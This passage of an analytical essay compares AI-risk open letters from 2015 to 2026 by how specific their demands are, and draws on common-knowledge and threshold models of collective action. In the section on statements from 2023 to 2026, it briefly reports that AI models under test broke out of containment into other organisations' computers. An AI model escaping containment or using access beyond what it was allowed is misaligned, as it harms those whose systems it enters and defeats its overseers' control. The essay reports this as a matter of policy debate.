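# Short Consensus Statements and Specific Policy Demands in AI Risk Advocacy

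## What have public statements on AI risk asked for since 2015?

Since 2015, people worried about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have described their concerns in open letters and invited others to sign. The signers have included computer scientists, economists, heads of AI companies, former presidents and, in 2025, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Their concerns include weapons that pick their own targets, mass unemployment, AI systems that escape their developers' control and human extinction.

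Anyone drafting a public statement on AI risk must decide how much to include. A one-sentence warning that AI is dangerous can attract signatures from people who agree on little else, and it shows the public that many experts are worried. A list of proposed laws gives legislators something to work with, but anyone who dislikes one item has a reason not to sign. Drafters have made very different choices, sometimes within the same organisation and year.

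A four-degree scale makes the results easier to compare. The lowest degree is a judgement only, in which the signers state what they believe and ask nobody to do anything in particular. The second is a procedural demand, a request that someone negotiate, build or decide something, with the content left open, such as "Governments should agree on rules for AI". The third is one specific demand, which names who should do what, so that an outsider could check whether they did it. An example is "AI companies should stop training larger models for six months". The highest degree is a programme of several demands. A minimal statement is a text of one or a few sentences that states a shared judgement and leaves out most or all remedies.

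A statement's length and the gravity of its warning do not determine how specific its demands are, since a single sentence can demand a ban and a long essay about extinction can demand nothing. Some statements fall between these degrees of specificity, most often because the signers want something prohibited but do not say who should prohibit it.

### Two letters from 2015

The earliest text in the series, the letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, came out of a conference for AI researchers in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, organized the conference and published the letter on 11 January.

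The letter is about 450 words long, in four paragraphs, and most of it is uncontroversial. The signers describe progress in speech recognition, translation and self-driving cars, and hope that AI might help to end disease and poverty. They make their request in one sentence near the end, where they "recommend expanded research" to make AI systems robust and beneficial and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They refer to the dangers of AI only as "pitfalls".

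Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the detail in a much longer attachment to the letter, a research agenda titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Stuart Russell is co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, a physicist, was FLI's contact for the letter. For the near term, they listed questions about jobs, privacy, weapons and liability for self-driving cars. They divided the engineering work into four problems: verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security against tampering, and control (if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?). Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. For systems that might one day surpass people at most mental tasks,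 they argued that a non-negligible probability was enough to justify a modest research effort, much as a homeowner insures against a fire that will probably never happen.

The list was explicitly illustrative and incomplete, so signatories endorsed a direction of research but no particular project. On the scale, the letter is a weak procedural demand because it specifies no funder, sum of money or date.

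The letter contained little to object to, and the range of signatories reflects that. They included Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute exists because of fears about superhuman AI. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports over 70 signatories at launch, and the total eventually reached 11,251. On 15 January, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, Elon Musk announced 10 million US dollars for research grants of the kind the letter recommended. Musk had attended the Puerto Rico conference, so his donation may have been as much part of a plan shared there as a response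 to the letter.

Half a year later, many of the same people signed a much more specific letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) appeared on 28 July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. Like the January letter, it has four paragraphs, and it is almost exactly as long, at about 430 words. But this letter also defines its subject, autonomous weapons, as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". The definition includes an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description, but not a cruise missile or a drone for which a human chooses every target.

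The signers argued that such weapons were feasible within years, and that if one major military power built them, the others would follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials, so armies would mass-produce them cheaply, and sooner or later terrorists, dictators and warlords would buy them on the black market. The signers also warned that killer robots could turn the public against AI as a whole, which would hurt their own field. They cited as a precedent the chemists and biologists who had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. They concluded by asking for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

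That is one specific demand, but the letter's text does not specify who should impose the ban. The organisers' press release, Robohub's *World’s leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), describes an effort to urge the United Nations to act, after an April meeting of the Convention on Conventional Weapons, the treaty forum where governments were discussing the subject. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, whom Communications of the ACM (2015) quoted on the day, wanted to "help move the UN talks along".

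The January agenda had already pointed out a second gap. In it, Russell and colleagues listed as open research questions whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough for a ban, whether a ban could be enforced in practice, and how to define "meaningful human control". In July, Russell and others asked for the ban anyway and used the undefined phrase to say what it would cover. This need not be a mistake, since diplomats hold treaty talks partly to settle definitions. But the phrase has stayed unsettled for a long time. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), an appeal to governments to agree on prohibitions for AI, still lists weapons that kill "without meaningful human control" as an example of what might be prohibited.

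The letter urging a ban on autonomous weapons made a more specific demand than the research letter, yet its final total of 34,378 signers was about three times as large. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reported over 1,000 researchers at launch. Most of the eventual signers were not experts, though. Stop Killer Robots (2015) recorded that only 2,981 signers worked in AI or robotics when the total stood at 20,171. A ban on killer robots is easier for the public to support than "expanded research".

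### Twenty-three principles at Asilomar

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants produced 23 principles for beneficial AI, grouped under research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Gizmodo reported that discussion was often contentious and that the organisers accepted a principle only if at least 90 per cent of attendees agreed. Somewhat more than 100 people attended, so a dozen or so dissenters could block a principle.

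A rule like that favours wording that nobody objects to. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's summary of the principles mentions human values, respect for existing laws and the prevention of an AI arms race. These are norms for how everyone should behave, with no deadlines or tasks for particular institutions. The Asilomar text has 23 principles but still sits near the bottom of the scale, because an outsider could not use the list to check what anyone had done. Wikipedia's *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* reports 1,797 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 from others.

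### Statements from 2023 to 2026

Signed statements became much more frequent from 2023 on, and other organisers joined the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote the best-known minimal statement, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which is about extinction. In October 2025, FLI released a one-sentence statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* describes the statement's first weeks. Economists issued a warning in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

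Employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models of their time, have also written letters. Stan (2026) reported the largest on its first day, in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the commentator thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The most recent row concerns containment, the technical barriers that keep an AI system under test from reaching outside networks. Several companies had disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken through such barriers and into other organisations' computers. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* summarises what scientists then proposed, and the Taiwanese news site UDN gives the count from the day of publication in *諾貝爾獎得主等專家籲採取行動 防失控AI威脅基礎設施*.

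| Statement | Organiser | Length | What the signers ask | Of whom | Degree | Signers at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Open letter of several paragraphs | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months | All AI labs | One specific demand | 31,810 in a later count |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | One sentence, 22 words | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody in particular | Judgement only | Several hundred |
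| Scientists' dialogues, 2023 to 2025 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | A joint statement after each meeting | Red lines and other safety measures | Governments and AI developers | Programme of several demands | Invited participants only |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Current and former employees of frontier AI companies | Open letter with four principles | Let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation | AI companies | Programme of several demands | 13 |
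| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI | About 180 words | Reach an international agreement on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | Governments | Procedural demand | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations in a later count |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | One sentence, 30 words | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support | Nobody in particular | One specific demand | Over 15,000 on the first day |
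| We Must Act Now, July 2026 | Economists Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham | Open statement | Study AI's economic effects and begin to build policies and institutions for them | Economists, policymakers, technology leaders | Procedural demand | Over 200 |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | About 155 words | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | US government | Procedural demand | 1,134 by Stan's count |
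| Containment letter, October 2026 | AI and cybersecurity scientists | Open letter with three recommendations | Keep models with hacking skills off outside networks by default; found an international standards body; report containment failures to it and publish them | Organisations that develop, deploy or test such models; governments | Programme of several demands | Over 200 on the first day, 463 soon after |

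The demands have not become steadily more specific over time. In March 2023 FLI asked for a halt of a stated length, but two months later the Center for AI Safety asked for nothing that anyone could check. That October, FLI and the youth organisation Encode Justice wrote a letter calling for three concrete US policies. The economists' letter of July 2026 asked for more research and preparation, much as AI researchers had in January 2015. Three months after the economists' letter, the containment letter listed particular measures.

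The extinction statement is the only text in the table that makes a judgement without a demand, and the later short texts contain demands. FLI's 2025 sentence is only eight words longer than the extinction sentence, and its signatories asked for the prohibition of an entire technology. Nine prominent texts are too few to establish a general trend, and a different selection might show it less clearly.

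Drafters keep a demand short mostly by omitting details of how to carry it out. After the superintelligence statement appeared, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that it lacked any detail on how a moratorium would work, as a Center for AI Safety newsletter noted. The writer Scott Alexander and others defended it as a spur to develop such details. The organisers of the red lines call gave governments a deadline of the end of 2026 but left the lines themselves to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Outsiders will be able to check whether an agreement exists by then, but the call gives them no standard for judging whether it prohibits the right things. The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier asked for the means to slow AI development but did not propose a speed.

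On 30 November 2026, three people who had signed the same 22-word statement on extinction risk in 2023 publicly asked for different things within hours of each other, which showed how much disagreement a short text can cover. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published a programme. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reported that he wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the companies, government power to halt a model's development, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to train the next. Sam Altman of OpenAI, writing with his colleague Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they left open where the first limit should lie, who would check, and what would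 happen to a company that broke the rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on one principle, that humans must always control AI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, covers all three proposals. None of the three men collected signatures for them.

The figures in the last column of the table can't be compared to measure how much support a statement loses by making a particular demand, because they count different things. Anyone could sign the superintelligence statement, which had 15,000 signatures on the first day, almost 65,000 within weeks and 134,015 later. Pacing the Frontier was for employees of frontier AI companies, so its 1,134 names may represent a larger share of the people who could have signed. Other campaigns count organisations, so a union with many thousands of members adds one to the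 total. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the technology institute of the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

Who signed a statement is more informative than how many did. FLI listed Nobel laureates, conservative broadcasters, a former US national security adviser and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the supporters of its 2025 statement, but not Altman, Amodei or Hassabis. This fits the idea that a demand loses particular people even as the number of signers grows, but the evidence is weak because the statements were also two and a half years apart and had different organisers. Company leaders do sign some demands. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed Pacing the Frontier,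 whose signers ask only for preparation. Four days before that letter, Microsoft and other companies had published another, which Willison read as an argument against restricting models that anyone can download. It had the backing of 235 companies, including OpenAI, which was among the later signers and also endorsed Pacing the Frontier.

People may refuse to sign a statement for reasons unrelated to its demands. LeCun signed the mild research letter of 2015 but not the containment letter of October 2026. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, he held that the recent break-outs came mainly from engineering errors and not from any existential threat. The letter's main recommendation is better engineering, so he seems to have disagreed more with its account of the danger than with its remedy.

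## Why was the 2023 extinction statement only one sentence long?

The Center for AI Safety released its statement on 30 May 2023. The signers declared in a single sentence that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, reproduced the whole statement where a journalist would normally quote an excerpt.

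The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, gave two purposes in a preamble. It said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and it hoped that a succinct text would remove this obstacle. It also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously, so that everyone would know this and know that others knew it too. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement; at 78 words, it is more than three times as long. The preamble is not part of the statement, so people could sign without agreeing with anything in it.

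### How the statement came about

David Krueger, then an assistant professor of computer science at Cambridge, says that he initiated the statement. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, he recalled that for most of his time in the field, researchers had treated human extinction from AI as taboo and feared that raising it would hurt their careers. In April 2023, shortly before the statement appeared, he complained of this silence in *Facing ai extinction*, a comment for New Scientist (Krueger, 2023). He described the White House press secretary failing to suppress her laughter at a question about whether AI might kill everyone on Earth, and asked why more experts weren't speaking up.

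The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* credits the Center with writing the text. That fits Krueger's account if he had the idea and the Center's staff drafted the statement, but it is unclear who settled on the 22 words.

*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that before making the statement public, the organisers shared it with a few high-profile experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. The statement then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. By the day of publication, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

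This order probably helped, because an AI company employee who saw Hinton's name on the list had less reason to fear looking like a crank than the first signer did.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that staff verified each signer by email or personal contact. It also lists signers from outside AI, including professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. AI professors from Chinese universities signed as well, but Meta's leaders did not.

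### Hendrycks's reasons for keeping it short

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, explained the statement's length to Roose on the day it was released. He wanted to unite experts who shared a general worry but might disagree about the particular risks or what to do. He had not wanted to present a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a list like that "dilutes the message".

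A long list of interventions can dilute a statement because readers may remember less of it and fewer people may sign it. Hendrycks wanted to unite people who disagreed, which suggests he was concerned about losing signers, but losing attention matters too. The New York Times and the BBC both put extinction in their headlines. If the signers had also endorsed 30 interventions, some editors would surely have led with licences or audits instead.

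Hendrycks's other reason was that he saw the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had so far voiced their concerns only in private. He also wanted to correct what he described as a common misconception, even among AI researchers, that there were only "a handful of doomers".

The statement's organisers wanted to show how many experts took the danger seriously, and including a remedy would have made that harder. If the text had proposed a new international agency, for example, experts who feared extinction but distrusted international agencies would not have signed, and outsiders would have underestimated how many experts were worried.

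In the week before the statement's release, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI executives had proposed cooperation among the leading AI companies, more technical research, and an international safety body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman also supported compulsory licences for companies that train the most advanced models. Because the statement mentioned none of these proposals, people who shared his worry about extinction but did not want OpenAI's plan could sign it alongside him.

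### What a signer agrees to

The text does commit its signers to something, and each part of the sentence adds to the commitment.

To mitigate a risk means to reduce it, so signatories don't promise to eliminate it. The word also covers almost any method. A researcher who wants more money for technical safety work can use it, and so can a campaigner who wants governments to shut down the largest data centres.

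Signers of a statement about "the risk of extinction from AI" accept that such a risk exists, but they don't say how large it is or when it might arrive. Someone who puts the chance at one per cent over the next century can sign the same statement as someone who expects extinction within ten years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later explained that he had signed because credible people needed to oppose the view that there was no risk, although nobody knew the probability or the timescale. Krueger is far more pessimistic. In the 2026 interviews in Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he called the end of humanity "more likely than not" on the current trajectory. The wording also doesn't specify the cause, which could be a system that escapes human control or a person who uses AI to build a weapon.

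The words "should be a global priority" commit signers to the most, because they make a claim about what the world should focus on. A person can think extinction is possible and still disagree with that claim. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) suspected that most signers thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. If so, they argued, existing harms deserved more weight, including growing inequality and governments' and companies' use of AI to restrict freedom.

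The statement's wording weakens their objection, because the signers called preventing extinction *a* global priority, not *the* global priority. The Center's staff also wrote in the press release that it was crucial to address AI's present harms. But attention is limited, so a new global priority does compete with the others. The statement gives no government or global institution a task, so if every government ignored it, nobody could point to one that had failed to do its part.

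Signers could also differ over "alongside". It may mean that AI is as dangerous as pandemics and nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list. The security expert Bruce Schneier took the comparison to be the main point. He wrote that he would happily put the three in the same bucket, and that spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". After seeing the headlines, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, two days after the release, that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all and that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". He added that he should learn not to sign group statements. If a careful reader can overlook a decisive word among 22, signers of a text with 30 proposals probably would not have weighed each of them.

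A slightly stronger adjective would have changed the commitment considerably. Krueger's own view is more demanding than the sentence he initiated, as the title of his later essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026), shows. A signer who is content to list AI with pandemics may well refuse to place it above everything else.

### What each extra clause costs

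A calculation shows why Hendrycks might worry about a menu of 30 items. Suppose the organisers invite 1,000 people, 90 per cent of them accept any given clause, and nobody signs a text containing a clause they reject. A text with one clause then gets 900 signatures.

What happens after that depends on who the objectors are. If a person's opinion of one clause tells you nothing about their opinion of the next, each new clause removes a tenth of the people who are left. With *k* clauses the number of signers is

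$$1000 \times 0.9^k$$

Suppose each clause has the support of 900 out of 1,000 potential signatories, and people sign only if they accept every clause. If objections to different clauses are independent, about 42 people would sign a statement with 30 clauses. If the same 100 people reject every clause, for instance because they oppose any regulation of AI, the organisers lose those 100 with the first clause and nobody after that. In the worst case, each clause loses a different 100 people, and nobody is left after the tenth.

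| Clauses in the text | Signers if the same 100 people reject every clause | Signers if objections are independent | Signers if each clause offends a different 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 5 | 900 | 590 | 500 |
| 10 | 900 | 349 | 0 |
| 30 | 900 | 42 | 0 |

So the number of signatories a statement loses depends less on how many clauses it has than on whether those clauses put off different people. A demand for licences and a demand for government inspectors will annoy much the same opponents of regulation, so a drafter who has included one loses few extra signatories by adding the other. Adding a warning about mass unemployment instead would probably lose a different group of people as well.

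A long statement can lose many potential signatories even if most people approve of each clause. To keep half of the 1,000 people through 30 independent clauses, the drafter would need almost 98 per cent of them to accept each one.

Real signers are often more forgiving than the calculation assumes. Each of the 23 Asilomar principles needed the approval of 90 per cent of the participants. If every principle had just reached that threshold and the objections had been independent, about 9 per cent of the participants would have agreed with the whole list. Thousands of people signed it anyway. Most of the principles may have passed easily, or the objections may have come from the same few people. Many signers probably also accepted the list despite disliking a principle or two. The number of signatures can't show how forgiving people were, because nobody knows how many read the list and decided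 not to sign.

Some people refuse to sign a letter because they object to a single clause. In an online discussion of the March 2023 pause letter, one participant liked the idea of a six-month pause but would not sign because the letter also called for safety protocols that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The participant did not believe that anyone knew how to write such protocols, but would have signed a letter that asked only for the pause.

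The calculation is harsher when the organisers need particular people. Suppose that a statement is hardly worth publishing without five of them, perhaps Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If each has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a clause, independently of the others, all five accept a one-clause text with a probability of

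$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

With three clauses there are 15 separate opportunities for someone to refuse, and the probability falls to

$$0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$$

An organiser can accept losing a tenth of the signers in exchange for a useful demand only if no particular signer is essential. If five particular people must sign, adding the demand might drive away the one journalists would have named in the headline.

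In practice, well-known people do not decide independently. They ask who else has signed, and the extinction statement went to some of the most respected people first. Each early signature may have made the next more likely, so 59 per cent is probably too low here. But if Hinton had objected to a clause and declined to sign, others might have declined too.

The evidence from 2023 is consistent with the calculation. Roose observed that the pause letter had more than 1,000 signers, but not many from the leading AI companies. The extinction statement had about a third as many signers, including the heads of three of those companies. But the pause letter also asked the companies to stop their most important work, and their leaders might have refused that request even if it had been one sentence long.

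### Ways to make a clause less costly

Leaving a clause out is the simplest way to avoid losing people over it, but drafters can also soften it. The five methods below, each with a drawback, could soften the demand "Governments should require a licence for training the most powerful AI models," which is close to the one Altman supported in 2023.

| What the drafter does | What the signers now endorse | What the drafter gives up |
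|---|---|---|
| Drop the clause | Nothing about licences | Readers can't tell that any of the signers want them |
| Make it more general | "Governments should regulate the most powerful AI models" | A government could comply by asking companies to fill in a form |
| Make it conditional | "Governments should require a licence if tests show that a model could help people build biological weapons" | Companies and governments can argue for years about what the tests show |
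| Postpone the content | "Governments should decide by the end of next year which models need a licence" | The hardest decision goes to people who may not share the signers' concerns |
| Move it to an annex | "Governments should regulate AI", with a separate paper that describes licences as one option | Any signer can disown the annex |

Drafters have used all of these methods. The 2015 research letter included an annex, FLI's 2025 statement attached two conditions to its proposed prohibition on superintelligence, and the red lines call left content to be settled later.

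The Center for AI Safety relied mainly on leaving out remedies and on the general phrase "global priority", which people could accept even if they had very different ideas of what a priority requires. Its staff put some stronger claims in the press release, which nobody had to sign. In it, Hendrycks called for institutions and guardrails, and for the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. Readers could learn a little more there about what the organisers had in mind, and a signer who disliked it could truthfully say that it was not part of the statement.

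The methods differ in how easily a drafter can recover what they have given up. An annex is already written, so an interested legislator can use it right away. If a clause is general or postponed, someone still has to get agreement on the details, and may find that the signers never agreed on them.

### People who refuse because a text says too little

The arithmetic above leaves out the signatures that an added clause can gain, since some people refuse to sign a text they think is too weak. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, wrote in TIME that he had not signed the pause letter because he thought it understated the seriousness of the situation and asked for too little to solve it. He also said that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed.

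Two months later Yudkowsky signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence, which did not ask for a pause, even though he had just declined to sign the six-month pause letter because it asked for too little. The most likely explanation is that anyone who asks for a six-month pause implies that the problem is small enough for six months to help. Someone who says only that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority implies nothing about how much action is enough, and can still demand far more elsewhere.

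A demand can therefore lose both people who think it goes too far and people who think it doesn't go far enough, and compromise may not bring them back. Suppose 1,000 people are invited to sign, 200 of them reject any pause, and another 100 refuse to endorse a temporary one. A call for a six-month pause gets 700 signatures. If the drafter asks for an indefinite pause instead, the 100 may join, but many of the 700 will leave. If the drafter removes the pause, all 1,000 can sign, provided they accept the rest of the statement.

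The statement's lack of remedies doesn't satisfy everyone. The AI professor Nello Cristianini was in favour of reducing any risk and prepared to work on it himself. But he wrote in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* that a statement worded this way was bound to create alarm, and that its drafters should probably be more specific about their concerns. An explanation of how AI might cause extinction would have made the text more acceptable to a reader like him. Hassabis signed the statement but would also have liked an extra sentence, acknowledging the benefits of AI.

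The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did the opposite of Yudkowsky. He signed the longer pause letter, which made a concrete demand, but not the one-sentence statement. Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat ‘overblown’ says AI sage Marcus* quotes him as not personally that concerned about extinction, at least for the time being, because the scenarios were "not that concrete". He worried more that companies were building systems they had little control over, which he considered dangerous but perhaps not literally a threat to human existence. The word "extinction" was enough to keep him from signing the shorter text. Shortening a statement removes many possible objections, but it leaves only the central claim, so a person who rejects that claim has no other reason to sign.

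Krueger got the famous signatories he wanted, but he told Mattila that he had been hoping for "more of a reaction from governments" after the statement. In his testimony he blamed this on the AI companies having become extremely powerful and therefore harder to regulate, rather than on the statement's wording. But he now makes the kind of demand that the statement lacked. He asked the Canadian parliamentarians for immediate international action to slow or pause AI development, and suggested that one simple way to stop the race would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei would have been very unlikely to sign a statement that included that proposal, because their companies depend on those chips.

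## How can a statement matter if it only says what its signers already believed?

Readers of the extinction statement learned who else was worried about AI. Knowing this can change how people behave even if nobody changes their mind about AI, which is why the Center for AI Safety wanted to create common knowledge. The signers had already formed their opinions, and the statement contained no new evidence about AI or explanation of how it might kill people.

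### Knowing something, and knowing that others know it

Everyone in a group can know a fact without knowing that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who have each heard that their instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who has heard. If one of them mentions the delay aloud, the others learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, that the others know that she knows, and so on without end. The remark turns the students' mutual knowledge of the delay into common knowledge.

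The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in a 1969 book about conventions. In *Agreeing to disagree*, Aumann (1976) defined a fact as common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

An old puzzle shows why the extra layers matter. Some people at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces. They can see every face except their own, and nobody says anything. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and that he will keep ringing a bell until every messy person has wiped their face.

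Suppose Ann and Ben are the only messy diners. Everyone can already see at least one messy face, so the cook has told them nothing new about faces. But until he spoke, Ann could not be sure that Ben knew anyone was messy, because if her own face was clean, he would see only clean faces. Now she knows that if her face were clean, Ben would realise the cook meant him and wipe his face at the first ring. He doesn't, so by the second ring Ann knows she is messy too. Ben reasons the same way about her, so both wipe their faces at the second ring. Three messy diners would need three rings. Without the announcement, they could all have sat there indefinitely.

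The political scientist Michael Chwe applied this reasoning to protests, ceremonies and advertising in *Rational Ritual* (2001). He studied coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part only if others do. Someone might join a protest only if the crowd will be large enough to make arrest unlikely. So besides hearing about the protest herself, she needs to know that others have heard about it and that they expect others to come.

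In Chwe's everyday example, two colleagues get separated on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to have a drink, and each colleague wants to go only if the other does. One sees the other look up at the shout but can't tell whether the other has seen her. She may well stay on the bus, even though both heard the invitation and would like to accept it.

A message's effect depends on how publicly people receive it as well as on what it says. Chwe found that advertisers paid more per viewer for popular television programmes than for less popular ones. Companies were willing to pay extra if they sold things that people buy partly because others do, since viewers of a popular programme know that many others are watching. News coverage had a similar effect for the extinction statement. A researcher who saw the headline could assume her colleagues had seen it too, which she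 could not have assumed about a private email.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone ever has common knowledge in the strict sense, which requires endless layers of people knowing what others know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes weaker versions. An AI researcher deciding whether to speak probably needs only two or three layers. She has to know that others share her worry, and that her colleagues know this too and so won't think her eccentric.

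### Why people hide an opinion that many others share

An opinion can stay hidden because nobody happens to mention it, or because people hide it on purpose. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for when people, under social pressure, say in public something other than what they believe in private. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he used the idea to explain why major revolutions come as a surprise. People who dislike their government hide their opinion as long as the opposition looks weak, which keeps it looking weak. A minor event that makes the opposition seem slightly larger can then bring down a government that had looked unshakeable.

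In *Now out of Never*, Kuran applied his theory to the communist governments that fell across Eastern Europe in the same year. East Europeans had concealed how much they disliked their governments, which misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

A silence like this can last because each person who keeps quiet makes the worry look rarer than it is. Suppose that 60 of the 100 researchers in a department worry about AI, but only five say so. A worried newcomer hears only those five, reasonably concludes that she is in a tiny minority, and keeps quiet, so the next newcomer also hears only five and concludes the same. More arguments about the dangers of AI won't end the silence, because the 60 already accept them.

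Sometimes most people hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one, a mistake psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) gives the example of white Americans in 1968, most of whom greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. Employees of AI companies argued similarly in a 2026 letter that attempts to divide them work only while they do not know where the others stand.

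### How one person can decide what a hundred do

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how many people will act if each is watching the others. A person's threshold is the number of others she has to see act before she acts herself. At that point the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks, so her threshold depends on her circumstances as well as her opinions. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than those with tenure. A doctoral student probably has a higher threshold for talking about extinction than Geoffrey Hinton does.

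Granovetter's main example was a crowd that might riot, but the model works equally well for 100 researchers who might speak out. Suppose their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one researcher at each number. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks although nobody else has. The one with threshold 1 has now seen one person speak and joins in, which is enough for the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are speaking.

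Now suppose a researcher whose threshold is 2 replaces the one whose threshold is 1. The researcher who spoke first still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so nobody joins in. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of speakers falls from 100 to one.

| People already speaking | People willing to speak, thresholds 0 to 99 | People willing to speak, threshold 1 changed to 2 |
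|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |

In general, let *r(t)* be the share of people speaking at time *t*, and *F(x)* the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

and the process stops when *F(r)* = *r*. In the altered group this happens at one per cent, because one per cent of the people have a threshold of one per cent or lower.

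An outsider would probably conclude that the whole original group was discontented, but that the altered group had one crank and 99 contented members. Granovetter warned against this kind of inference, because nearly identical groups can behave in completely different ways. A group can even stay silent when everyone in it is keen to speak. If all 100 researchers have a threshold of 1, each will speak only after someone else has, so nobody starts.

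Real groups are less fragile than the one in this example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in how individuals behave can make the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. Someone who normally waits for two others might speak after one, perhaps because she is angry that day, and so fill the gap left by a missing person. A single missing person is therefore unlikely to be the reason a whole profession stays silent for years.

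Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that he had talked about extinction risk at every opportunity for over a decade. In Granovetter's terms, his threshold was close to zero. Few others joined him for much of that time, which suggests that many researchers were waiting for many more people to speak first.

### Publishing many names at once

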